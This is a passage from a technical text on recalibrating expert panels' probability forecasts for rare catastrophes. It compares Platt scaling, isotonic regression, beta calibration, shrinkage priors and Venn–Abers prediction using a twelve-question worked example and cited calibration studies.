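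Besides random error, Ariely and colleagues list several other proposed explanations, all controversial. According to one, people look overconfident because researchers choose too many hard or tricky questions. An analyst who picks memorable surprises as seed questions would have the same problem, since the fitted slope would partly reflect the choice of questions. They also describe the hard–easy effect, in which people are generally overconfident in subjects where they get fewer than about 75% of answers right and underconfident where they get more.

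Laboratory work on relative frequencies gives similar reasons not to borrow a slope. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, most of the 22 subjects overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) reports that experimenters can change both the slope and the intercept by changing the task. Even one person's slope can therefore change with the task, so a slope estimated from the seed questions may not apply to a different kind of target question.

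### One straight line from 90% to 0.1%

Platt scaling fits a straight line in log odds, so it uses the same slope for a forecast of 90% and a forecast of 0.1%. The straight line is exactly right if, for example, the log odds of forecasts for events and for non-events are both normally distributed, with different means but the same spread. If the spreads differ, the correct relationship is a curve with a squared term, as *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) derives.

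In the running example, the spreads are 1.8 for the five events and 1.3 for the seven non-events, a difference that could easily be chance. If we take these spreads at face value, then below about 0.9% the recalibrated probability rises as the forecast falls, and a stated 0.1% becomes 15%. That result isn't credible, but the straight line avoids it only by assuming equal spreads, and twelve questions are too few to test that assumption.

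The lowest forecast in the example is 2%, so there is no data for the part of the line that matters most for a catastrophe. An analyst could keep the intercept-only fit down to 2% and change the slope below that to 0.5 or 1.5. A stated 0.1% would become 1.0% with a slope of 0.5 and 0.05% with a slope of 1.5, and both maps would fit the twelve outcomes exactly as well as the straight line does.

There is also a psychological reason to expect a bend. *The bounded rationality of probability distortion* proposes that people represent probabilities internally on a log-odds scale with a limited range, so different probabilities beyond either end would feel much the same. Experts who never give a forecast below 1% behave this way. Suppose that the events such a panel puts at 1% happen one time in a thousand on average, while its 10% forecasts are accurate. A straight line that corrects both has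 a slope of nearly 2, and it would turn a forecast of 50% into 89%. If the analyst fits the line mainly to the moderate forecasts instead, the 1% forecasts stay about ten times too high. No recalibration map could recover the differences between the risks that the panel lumped together at 1%.

A cluster of answers at 50% causes a different problem, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. If events given 50% happen 10% of the time, and events given 40% happen 40% of the time, a forecast of 50% should be corrected to a lower probability than a forecast of 40%. Platt scaling with a positive slope cannot do this, and neither can isotonic regression, the more flexible method in the next section, because neither can give a higher forecast a lower corrected probability. It is better to ask the people who answered 50% what they meant.

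More data would not cure a wrong shape. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Kull and colleagues offer a modest extension, beta calibration, which lets the two ends of the scale bend differently:

logit(q) = c + u·ln p − v·ln(1 − p)

When u = v, this is Platt scaling on log odds. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so u alone controls the slope there, and forecasts near 90% have much less influence on the correction at 0.1%. But this adds a third parameter, and the twelve questions, with only five events, were too few to estimate even the second precisely.

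## Isotonic regression and its overfitting on small samples

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher forecast should never get a lower corrected probability, and it fits the rest of the recalibration map to the outcomes. This appeals to an analyst who suspects that a panel's errors don't follow a logistic curve, but with a few dozen outcomes the map is far too flexible.

### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

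Among all functions m that never decrease, isotonic regression picks the one that minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − m(pᵢ))²

where pᵢ is the forecast on question i and yᵢ is the outcome, 1 or 0. This sum is the Brier score on the calibration set times the number of questions. The same function also gives the best log score that any non-decreasing map can reach on the calibration set, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two scores.

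*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) describes the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the usual way to fit an isotonic regression. The algorithm orders the questions from the lowest forecast to the highest and starts with the outcomes as the corrected probabilities. Wherever one value is higher than the next, which violates the required order, it pools the two questions into a block and assigns their average outcome to both. It keeps pooling neighbouring blocks until no block has a higher value than the one after it.

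In the twelve-question example, the outcomes in order of forecast are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first violation is between the 8% question, whose event happened, and the 10% question, whose event didn't. Pooling them gives 1/2. The 15% question has outcome 0, below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the average to 1/3. The 20% question then lowers it to 1/4. The 30% and 45% questions are also in the wrong order, and pooling them gives 1/2. No violations remain, and the map has four steps.

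| Stated forecasts | Outcomes | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 3%, 5% | no, no, no | 0 |
| 8%, 10%, 15%, 20% | yes, no, no, no | 25% |
| 30%, 45% | yes, no | 50% |
| 60%, 75%, 90% | yes, yes, yes | 100% |

The order in which the algorithm deals with violations makes no difference to the result. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, use an equivalent formula, in which the corrected value for the k-th question is

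min over j ≥ k of (max over i ≤ k of the average outcome of questions i to j)

### Zeros, ones and lost distinctions

A stated probability of 0.1% is lower than any given for the seed questions, so isotonic regression assigns it no value. The natural choice is to extend the nearest step, which would put the probability of a catastrophe at zero. If the catastrophe then happened, the log score would be infinite. The score would also be infinite if an event that the panel put at 60% failed to happen, because the fitted map turns 60% into 100%.

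The zero has little to do with how well the panel is calibrated. For the lowest forecast, the formula reduces to the smallest average outcome over any run of questions that starts with that forecast, which is zero whenever that event doesn't happen. If the 2% forecast is calibrated, the lowest step will therefore be zero 98% of the time, however well or badly the panel judged the other questions.

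In the remaining 2% of cases, the corrected probability is far too high for a catastrophe. Every corrected value is an average over a block, so with n questions the smallest possible value above zero is 1/n. That is 8.3% with twelve questions and 2.5% with forty. An analyst would need at least a thousand questions before isotonic regression could turn any forecast into 0.1%. Replacing the zeros with a small floor, say 0.1%, keeps the log score finite, but the corrected probability of the catastrophe is then just the floor that the analyst chose. (The next section covers Venn–Abers prediction, a variant that avoids exact zeros and ones.)

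The steps also erase distinctions the panel made. Forecasts of 8% and 20% both become 25%, although the panel thought one event more than twice as likely as the other. The map exaggerates differences between forecasts on separate steps, so 5% becomes zero while 8% becomes 25%. The data don't determine where between 5% and 8% the jump belongs, so a forecast of 6% could become either zero or 25%.

Rossellini and colleagues work out the largest number of steps that n yes-or-no outcomes can produce. Each step is a block of questions, and no two blocks can have the same average outcome. A block needs at least one question to average 0 or 1, two to average 1/2, and three to average 1/3 or 2/3. These five blocks use ten questions, and a sixth, with an average such as 1/4, would need four more. Twelve questions can therefore give at most five steps. Forty can give at most eleven, and only if the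 outcomes fall in a very particular order.

### Changing one outcome

Suppose that the event with the 3% forecast had happened. This would be only mildly surprising, since even a calibrated panel has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of its three lowest-rated events happen. The algorithm would pool the 3% and 5% questions into a block with an average of 1/2. Because that is higher than the next block's average of 1/4, it would then pool the two blocks and give all six questions from 3% to 20% a probability of 2/6, or 33%. The table compares this with the effect of the same change on the two maps from the previous section.

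| Method | Stated 3%, before and after | Stated 0.1%, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0 → 33% | 0 → 0 |
| Platt scaling, both parameters | 5.8% → 23% | 0.16% → about 4% |
| Platt scaling, intercept only | 6.7% → 11% | 0.23% → 0.40% |

Isotonic regression is the least stable of the three methods within the range of the seed questions. A single outcome raises its probability estimate from zero to one third. The same outcome raises the estimate from two-parameter Platt scaling fourfold and the estimate from the intercept-only version by a factor of 1.6.

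Below that range, the problem is two-parameter Platt scaling. An event at the low end of the data flattens the line, cutting its slope from 1.06 to 0.56, and the effect grows the further the analyst extends the line. For a catastrophe that the panel puts at 0.1%, that event raises the corrected probability roughly 25-fold, even though the panel considered the event thirty times as likely as the catastrophe.

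Isotonic regression looks stable at 0.1% only because the 2% event still hasn't happened. If that event had happened instead of the 3% one, isotonic regression would have pooled all seven questions from 2% to 20% into a single step of 2/7, and its calibrated estimate for a stated 0.1% would have risen from zero to 29%. Platt scaling would have raised the stated 0.1% to about 6%.

The intercept-only version would still have given 0.40%. Its corrected forecasts must add up to the number of events, and nothing else about the outcomes affects the fit, so it doesn't matter which of the unlikely events happened. For the same reason, this version can't detect when a panel exaggerates small risks and understates large ones.

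### Bias, variance and sample size

Statisticians describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the map can't take the right shape. Variance is the error from fitting the accidents of one particular sample. Isotonic regression has hardly any bias as long as higher forecasts mean higher frequencies, but its variance is large. The 25% step in the example is based on only four outcomes. If the true frequency there is 25%, the average of four independent outcomes has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

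The overfitting doesn't show on the calibration set. Each step equals the observed frequency in its block, so a reliability diagram of the corrected forecasts would lie exactly on the diagonal. To reveal it, the analyst can leave out one question, fit the map to the other eleven, correct the forecast on the omitted question, and repeat this for all twelve.

| Map | Brier score on the questions used for fitting | Brier score on left-out questions |
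|---|---|---|
| None (the panel's own forecasts) | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Intercept only | 0.143 | 0.18 |
| Platt scaling, both parameters | 0.144 | 0.21 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.104 | 0.27 |

(For isotonic regression, each left-out forecast takes the value of the nearest remaining question in log odds.)

Isotonic regression has by far the best score on the questions it was fitted to and the worst on the questions left out. Ignoring the panel and forecasting each question with the base rate of the other eleven would have scored 0.29, so the correction removed nearly all the information in the panel's forecasts. Isotonic regression's log score on the left-out questions is infinite, because it gave zero probability to the 8% event, which happened, and certainty to the 45% event, which didn't. None of the three corrections helped on these questions, but twelve questions are too few to rank the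 methods in general, and more than half of the gap between isotonic regression and the uncorrected forecasts comes from the 45% question alone.

More data reduce the variance of both methods, but at different rates. *Calibration Meets Reality* (Sinaga and Nair, 2025) derives from standard theory that the error in Platt scaling's two parameters falls in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the logistic shape is right. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) proves that isotonic regression's average squared error falls at a rate between (log n)/n, when the true curve is flat, and n^(−2/3), when it rises steadily. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) describes n^(−2/3) as the worst case and notes that the error falls much faster when the true curve is made of steps.

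An informative panel has a rising calibration curve, so the slower rate applies to isotonic regression. Its squared error shrinks as n^(−2/3), which means its typical error shrinks as n^(−1/3). Halving the typical error takes four times as many questions with Platt scaling and eight times as many with isotonic regression. Going from 40 questions to 1,000 would cut the typical error to a fifth with Platt scaling but only to about a third with isotonic regression.

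Isotonic regression becomes more accurate than Platt scaling once Platt scaling's bias outweighs its smaller random error. Suppose, with invented constants, that Platt scaling has a random error of 50/√n percentage points, and that isotonic regression has a random error of 50/n^(1/3) points and no bias. If assuming the wrong shape gives Platt scaling a bias of 5 points, isotonic regression becomes more accurate at about 850 questions. If the bias is 10 points, the crossover comes at about 85. With 40 questions, the bias would have to exceed 12 points for isotonic regression to be more accurate. No single number of questions can therefore determine which method is better, because the crossover depends on the size of the bias.

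Isotonic regression has one theoretical advantage over Platt scaling. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its expected calibration error on new cases shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows, whatever the relation between forecasts and outcomes, provided the cases are independent draws from the same population. Nobody can prove the same for Platt scaling, because it gives every distinct forecast a distinct corrected value. But the guarantee is uninformative for a small panel. The error bound is proportional to n^(−1/6)·√(log n), which is about 1 for forty questions even before multiplying by the constant, and calibration error can't exceed 1. Earlier work they cite gives a faster rate, n^(−1/3), under a mild assumption about the true curve.

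### The crossover in practice

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana measured the crossover in 2005. They trained ten kinds of classifier on eight problems, including income prediction, letter recognition and two medical datasets, then corrected the classifiers' outputs using calibration sets that doubled in size from 32 to 8,192 cases. They measured squared error on separate test cases, repeated each comparison ten times, and reported results by calibration set size for nine of the ten classifiers.

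Platt scaling was more accurate than isotonic regression for all nine classifiers when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always at least as good. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, a companion paper on boosted decision trees, found a later crossover, at about 2,000 cases. Boosted trees push their outputs away from 0 and 1 in a way that a logistic curve fits well, so Platt scaling has little bias on them.

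For classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as neural networks and logistic regression, neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression helped much even with large calibration sets, and both did harm with small ones. A panel with forty resolved questions is near the bottom of the range they tested, where an unnecessary correction does harm. Their version of Platt scaling used the classifiers' raw outputs, so the crossover for the log-odds version may occur at a larger sample size.

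### Comparisons from 2026

Isotonic regression can make overconfidence worse. Martin-Maroto and colleagues recently used their calibrated size ratio to test XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree classifier, for dangerous overconfidence on fifteen datasets. They fitted isotonic regression and Platt scaling on held-out data and called a result risky if the ratio exceeded its expected value by more than one standard deviation. The uncorrected outputs were risky on six datasets, the isotonic ones on eleven and the Platt-scaled ones on three.

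Under a normal approximation, even perfectly calibrated outputs would exceed one standard deviation about 16% of the time, or on two or three datasets in fifteen, so the result for Platt scaling is close to what chance would produce. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the counts were two for the uncorrected outputs, ten for isotonic regression and none for Platt scaling. Martin-Maroto and colleagues attribute the isotonic failures to the end steps. A block at either end that happens to contain only one kind of outcome gets a value of exactly 0 or 1, so a single later exception is an event that was given zero probability. On several datasets this pushed the ratio above 100,000.

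Two medical studies found overfitting even with calibration sets larger than any catastrophe panel could provide. In one, Ghawami (2026, *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities*) tested three models that predict breast cancer survival from tissue images and genetic data. Ghawami split 1,004 patients into five folds and, for each fold, fitted the correction on predictions for the other four, which gave about 360 usable cases. After isotonic regression, all three models still failed a calibration test on four of the five folds. After Platt scaling, they failed on one, two and three folds respectively.

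The calibration test is a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which has low power, and each fold had only about thirty deaths. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, but low power doesn't explain why the isotonic versions failed much more often on the same patients.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports calibration slopes on test data of 0.79 to 1.00 after Platt scaling and 0.51 to 0.83 after isotonic regression. A slope below 1 means that forecasts are too extreme. The study attributes the lower slopes after isotonic regression to overfitting on a small calibration set. Isotonic regression never gave a better Brier score than Platt scaling. Isotonic regression used to correct overconfidence can instead create it, because steps based on few outcomes tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

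The closest analogue to an expert panel is a study of language models' stated confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models to answer multiple-choice questions from two sets and state their confidence as a percentage. Each of the 22 combinations of model and question set had 200 questions for fitting the correction. Isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all.

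Isotonic regression nevertheless had the lower expected calibration error in 12 of the 22 combinations, against 7 for Platt scaling and 3 ties. That measure doesn't account for discrimination, so it didn't penalize isotonic regression for merging levels. The models' confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so there was little discrimination to lose. A panel that discriminates well would lose more discrimination from merging fifteen levels.

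Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, avoid this weakness by comparing methods on the Brier score. A correction can't improve how well a forecaster separates events from non-events, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration, and any loss of that separation makes the score worse. They ran nearly 2,000 experiments, more than half on yes-or-no outcomes, for which three logistic maps did best, among them Platt scaling on log odds and beta calibration. Methods that sort forecasts into steps ranked well on calibration error but often produced a worse Brier score than no correction.

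A variant of isotonic regression that joins the steps with sloping lines did better than the standard version. Berta and colleagues conclude that flexibility can help if it is constrained, for example by a penalty on rough curves. They chose the Brier score as their main measure partly because the log score can be infinite, but the Brier score penalises maps with zeros and ones less than the log score does.

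Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, report Brier and log scores for 21 classifiers. On average, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 3.74%, more than Platt scaling did, but slightly worsened the log score. Platt scaling improved the log score by 9.75% on average, though in only about half of the cases. Each classifier gave up some training data for the calibration set, so part of any deterioration may come from the smaller training set and not from the correction. Still, the contrast between the two scores is what one would expect if isotonic regression usually produces reasonable probabilities but occasionally assigns a probability of 0 to an event that happens or 1 to an event that doesn't.

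### Where isotonic regression wins

Isotonic regression is the better choice when the distortion isn't logistic and data are plentiful. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found this with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats related pieces of evidence as independent and so pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, which is the wrong shape for correcting such outputs, and isotonic regression overtook it once there were enough cases. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) argues more generally that the best correction is often far from a logistic curve, so insisting on one with a very large dataset gives up the chance to learn the true shape.

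*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recalibrated five classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. The training procedure had given extra weight to the rarer outcome, and the resulting probabilities clustered in two groups. Isotonic regression performed best on four of the five classifiers over fifteen runs with different random seeds. Platt scaling worked well on the worst-calibrated classifiers but made one that was already well calibrated slightly worse.

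When events are rare, isotonic regression needs a very large number of cases. Phelps and colleagues included it in a simulation where the average probability of the event was as low as 0.22%, using calibration sets of 100,000 and 1 million cases. At that rate, the smaller set would contain about 220 events, while a set of 40 questions would have less than a 10% chance of containing any.

One counterexample is *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which found that isotonic regression beat Platt scaling with only tens of labelled examples, most of them from the same class. But the study used the corrected probabilities as an intermediate step in choosing which images to label and then estimating a classifier's accuracy. It compared the accuracy of those estimates, so an error in an individual probability mattered only through its effect on them. A catastrophe panel's client would use the individual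 probability directly.

### From classifiers to panels

All of these experiments tested machine classifiers. The arithmetic of isotonic regression applies equally to people, because the zeros, the minimum of 1/n and the standard error of a four-question step don't depend on who made the forecasts. The crossover at 200 to 1,000 cases transfers less well to people, because it reflects the distortions of particular classifiers.

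Experts might distort probabilities in ways that suit isotonic regression better. For example, a panel that never goes below 1% produces a bend that no logistic curve can follow. Experts also tend to give round numbers, which leaves fewer distinct levels for the regression to merge. But most of the experiments drew their calibration and test cases from the same population, while an analyst picks seed questions by hand, and the outcomes of many of them may share a cause. Shared causes lower the effective sample size and put the panel even further below the crossover.

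Entering the experts' individual judgments separately doesn't solve the problem, because the steps would still be fitted to only forty outcomes. The map would also still assign zero probability to every forecast below the lowest one any expert gave for an event that happened.

The experiments average the error over hundreds or thousands of test cases, nearly all within the range of the calibration set. But a catastrophe panel needs one corrected probability far below that range, where isotonic regression can only return the value of its lowest step. In the twelve-question example, that value is 0 or 29%, depending on whether a single event forecast at 2% happened.

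## Priors, shrinkage and stepwise choice of the map

Several maps lie between leaving the forecasts alone and fitting an isotonic regression. Each map in the table can reproduce every map above it, so each fits the twelve questions of the running example at least as well as the one above it.

| Map | Free parameters | Log score on the questions used for fitting | 0.1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.485 | 0.1% |
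| Intercept only | 1 | 0.437 | 0.23% |
| Platt scaling, both parameters | 2 | 0.436 | 0.16% |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.423 | 3.4% |
| Isotonic regression | no fixed number | 0.303 | 0 |

The choice of map affects the corrected probability of the catastrophe far more than it affects the fit. Adding beta calibration's third parameter improves the log score by 0.013 but multiplies the corrected probability by about 20.

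Kull and colleagues derive beta calibration by assuming that forecasts for events and for non-events each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The ratio of two such curves gives the three-parameter formula from the section on Platt scaling, in which u controls the slope at the low end and v controls the slope at the high end. Both must be at least 0 to ensure that the map never decreases. In the example, u is about 0.33 and v is about 3. The curve is steep at the top because every event forecast at 60% or more happened. The event forecast at 8% flattens the bottom of the curve, which determines how the map adjusts a forecast of 0.1%.

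With more data, the third parameter often helps. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, beta calibration improved the log score in 67.1% of cases and Platt scaling in 49.8%. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how much data each kind of map needs. They fitted a separate map for each type of question to correct the confidence of Laya, an AI model that picks an answer from a list of options. A one-parameter map needed 10 labelled answers per type to bring the average calibration error below 65% of its original value, while Platt scaling needed 20 and isotonic regression 80. These numbers are low partly because Laya's calibration errors were large. On one type of question, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%.

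An analyst can also favour the low end by keeping the two-parameter line and weighting the questions. Mishra and colleagues give more weight to cases near the risk level at which a decision would change, and they suggest reporting the average weight as the share of the sample effectively used. If an analyst gave full weight to the five forecasts of 10% or less and one fifth to the other seven, the effective sample would be 6.4 questions out of twelve.

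### Four levels of calibration

Clinical statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, which correspond roughly to these maps. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets them out as follows.

| Level | What it requires | Map that aims at it | Events needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the overall frequency | Intercept only | about 55 |
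| Weak | Intercept 0 and slope 1 | Intercept and slope | about 75 |
| Moderate | Of events given 10%, one in ten happen, and so on for every forecast | Beta calibration, isotonic regression | 200, and 200 non-events |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of circumstances | None that uses only the stated probability | out of reach |

The figure of 200 is their advice, and the two smaller figures are calculated for independent questions with forecasts spread like those in the running example. About 180 questions, with 55 events, would be enough to estimate the intercept to within a factor of 1.5 in the odds either way, at 95% confidence. Estimating the slope to within 0.25 would take about 250 questions, with 75 events. With forty questions, the margins are a factor of 2.4 in the odds for the intercept and 0.6 for the slope.

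Matching the mean level isn't enough, because Anna does that by always saying 25%, without telling anyone which events are likely. Strong calibration would require a panel's 5% forecasts to be right for epidemics, wars and every other subject separately. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian. They simulated a risk model with only 81 possible kinds of patient. Even when they fitted it to 10,000 patients and checked it on another 10,000, the risks for individual kinds were visibly off. The results were nearly perfect with 10 million.

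A client needs the moderate level of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues prove that someone who acts whenever a moderately calibrated risk exceeds a threshold will do at least as well, on average, as someone who always acts or never does. Forty questions are enough only for a rough check of the two lower levels, which don't come with that guarantee.

### The closed testing procedure

An analyst who tries several maps and keeps whichever fits significantly better will find a spurious improvement too often. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models*, propose a fixed sequence of tests that keeps the chance of an unnecessary correction near 5%. They start with the most flexible option, which for a clinical model means estimating every coefficient again. A panel has no coefficients, but beta calibration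 can take that place:

1. Test beta calibration against no correction. If it doesn't fit significantly better, leave the forecasts alone.
2. Otherwise, test it against the intercept-only map. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use the intercept-only map.
3. Otherwise, test it against Platt scaling. If it doesn't fit significantly better, use Platt scaling. If it does, use beta calibration.

Each test compares twice the difference in log likelihood with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters (here 3, 2 and 1). In the running example, the first statistic is 1.5, below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the procedure stops and leaves the 0.1% estimate unchanged.

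The panel may still need correction. The 95% interval for the intercept-only map runs from halving the panel's odds to multiplying them by ten, so the outcomes are compatible with no error and with a very large one. Forty questions would help only moderately. If the panel's stated odds were half what they should be on every question, the first step would detect this about a quarter of the time. A direct test of the intercept, with one degree of freedom, would detect it about a third of the time. An analyst who would never use beta calibration on so few outcomes should therefore leave that map out of the sequence.

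The clinical examples show the same pattern. Vergouwe and colleagues applied a model of death after brain injury to patients for whom the correct slope was 1.25, and the error became statistically significant only at around 660 patients. But in a model of prostate cancer, the odds were too low by a factor of about 13, and the procedure selected the intercept correction at nearly every sample size. For children with fever, it kept the original model in 65% of the smaller samples and selected the most flexible option in 30%. A small sample can therefore make both the choice of map and the estimates unstable.

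*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that closed testing never did better than re-estimating the intercept, or the intercept and slope, and often needed substantially more data. The 5% significance level is also questionable for a catastrophe panel. It limits the chance of correcting a panel that was right, but failing to correct one that understates the risk tenfold could be a much worse mistake.

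### Shrinkage towards no correction

A test either applies a correction in full or rejects it. Shrinkage applies part of it, and a larger part when there are more data. The analyst chooses a and b to maximize

ℓ(a, b) − a²/(2s²) − (b − 1)²/(2t²)

where ℓ is the log likelihood. The two subtracted terms are a ridge penalty, which grows as the map moves away from a = 0 and b = 1, the values that change nothing. The same formula gives the most probable a and b for a Bayesian who starts with normal priors centred on 0 and 1, with standard deviations s and t. A small t expresses confidence that the slope is near 1.

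In this example, the prior on b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the prior on a is flat, so the prior shrinks only the slope. The data alone give a slope of 1.06 with a standard error of 0.59. Under a normal approximation, the combined slope is the average of the prior mean and the data estimate, weighted by inverse variance. The weights are 11.1 for the prior and 2.9 for the data, which gives a slope of 1.01. With that slope, the intercept falls from 0.91 to 0.85, and a stated 0.1% becomes about 0.2%.

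If the 3% event had happened, the data would have given a slope of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.41. The combined slope would be 0.84, and an estimate of 0.1% would become about 0.9%, compared with about 4% under unpenalized Platt scaling. The table shows the same calculation for other priors.

| Prior standard deviation of b | 0.1% becomes | 0.1% becomes, if the 3% event had happened |
|---|---|---|
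| 0 (intercept only) | 0.23% | 0.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.23% | 0.45% |
| 0.3 | 0.22% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 0.18% | 3.0% |
| No prior | 0.16% | about 4% |

The prior makes the estimate much more stable, but the estimate is still imprecise. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the corrected 0.1% runs from about 0.007% to 6%. Van Calster and colleagues warned in 2019 that penalties do not fully resolve the uncertainty of small datasets.

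Shrinkage also keeps the estimates finite where maximum likelihood fails. For small probabilities it does so better than Platt's softened targets, because it pulls the forecasts towards what the panel said rather than towards 50%. Suppose a panel gives 1% to each of forty events and none happens. With a flat prior on the intercept a, its estimate would still go to minus infinity, so a needs a prior too. If that prior has a standard deviation of 1, the map turns 1% into 0.75% and 0.1% into 0.07%. Platt's targets would turn both into 2.4%.

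### Priors from earlier panels

The best source for the prior would be earlier panels that answered similar questions in the same format. The analyst fits a slope to each panel, calculates the variance of the slopes, and subtracts the part due to noise. For example, if the fitted slopes of many forty-question panels have a standard deviation of 0.44, and each slope has a standard error of 0.32, the true slopes have a standard deviation of √(0.44² − 0.32²), or about 0.3. With only five earlier panels, this estimate would be very uncertain.

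A prior biases the estimate when the new panel differs from the old ones. Suppose the new panel's true slope is 0.5 because its members all relied on the same few reports and counted them several times. Forty questions carry about as much weight as the prior in the example, so the combined slope would be about 0.76, roughly halfway between the prior slope and the true one. For a forecast of 0.1%, the corrected odds would then be roughly five times too low. A prior based on slopes measured on individual forecasters would also bias the estimate, since those slopes are usually too low for a combined forecast. The safest course is to fix the prior before seeing the outcomes and to report the result under two or three alternative priors, as in the table above.

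### A map for each expert

Using one map for all experts can worsen calibration when they err in opposite directions. Khan and Misri found the same problem across question types with the model Laya, which was overconfident on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall calibration error was only 0.073. Fitting a single one-parameter correction raised the error to 0.173, while fitting one for each type lowered it to 0.039. But one type had only 25 questions, and the 95% interval for its correction ranged from strong sharpening to almost no change.

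A hierarchical model is a compromise between one shared map and a separate map for each expert. It gives each expert an intercept and a slope, assumes that these vary around a group average, and estimates the average and the spread together with the individual values. Suppose the group's slopes have an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimate from one expert's answers alone is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.6. That estimate gets a weight of 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.2, so her slope becomes 0.82. If she had answered many more questions, her own estimate would get more weight.

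Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, used the same idea within a clinical model. They re-estimated the model's coefficients at two London hospitals, with 1,422 patients at one and 873 at the other, and used a ridge penalty to pull the coefficients towards the values that a simple recalibration would give. The penalty improved calibration. Turner and colleagues have fitted a hierarchical model to human forecasters, and their results belong with the methods for combining experts.

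A hierarchical model has only as many outcomes to learn from as there are questions, however many experts answer them. If thirty experts answer the same twelve questions and one unlikely event happens, all thirty slopes fall, and so does the group average. A model that treats the 360 judgments as independent would understate the uncertainty of that average by a factor of up to √30, or about 5.5. To prevent this, the analyst can add a term for each question, shared by all the experts. The group's map is then about as uncertain as one fitted to the combined forecasts, and the hierarchical model's advantage is that it also estimates how the experts differ.

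### Venn–Abers prediction

Venn–Abers prediction shows how much a single outcome could change an isotonic map. The analyst adds the new case to the calibration set and fits the isotonic regression twice, first counting it as a non-event and then as an event. The fitted values for the new case, p₀ and p₁, serve as its lower and upper probabilities.

For a stated 0.1% in the running example, counting the catastrophe as a non-event gives p₀ = 0. Counting it as an event puts a 1 at the bottom of the list. The algorithm then pools this 1 with the six non-events and one event up to the 20% forecast, which gives p₁ = 2/8, or 25%.

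The pair for a stated 0.1%, and for every other forecast below 2%, is therefore 0 and 25%. The gap shows how little information twelve outcomes provide about small risks. If forty questions had all resolved "no", the pair would be 0 and 1/41 (2.4%). Lowering the upper value to 0.1% would require at least 999 questions without an event.

*Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* proves that one of the two values is perfectly calibrated if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population. The calibrated value is the one that matches the actual outcome, so nobody knows in advance which it is. The guarantee also doesn't cover a catastrophe, because a catastrophe is not a random draw from the population of seed questions.

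A client who wants one number can merge the pair with the formula

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)

which makes the worst-case loss in log score the same whether or not the event happens. Merging gives up the guarantee, and for small risks the result is poor. It turns the pair of 0 and 25% into 20%, two hundred times what the panel said. For a catastrophe, the pair is useful as a warning and the merged number is not useful at all.

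Venn–Abers prediction does better with large samples. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it improved the log score by 14.2% on average, more than any other method they tried, and that it caused large losses in score less often than beta calibration did. Berta and colleagues, who ranked methods by Brier score, found that it barely improved on the uncorrected forecasts in their experiments with tabular data.

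### Testing a map on whole questions

The analyst should test a map on questions that were not used to fit it. With a panel, this means holding out every expert's answer to those questions. Suppose thirty experts answer forty questions and the analyst randomly holds out a fifth of the 1,200 judgments. About 24 judgments on each question remain in the fitting data, along with its outcome. If the experts gave forecasts near 8% on a question and the event happened, a flexible map can raise forecasts near 8% to fit that outcome. It will then appear accurate on the six or so judgments held out from the same question. Questions that share a cause should be held out together for the same reason.

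Khan and Misri measured a similar effect on 1,065 questions from seven sets. When they held out random questions, correcting each type separately reduced the average error across types from 0.143 to 0.073. When they held out one whole set at a time, the error fell only to 0.099, and it rose on two sets. They repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the model, and the correction helped 31 in the random test but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

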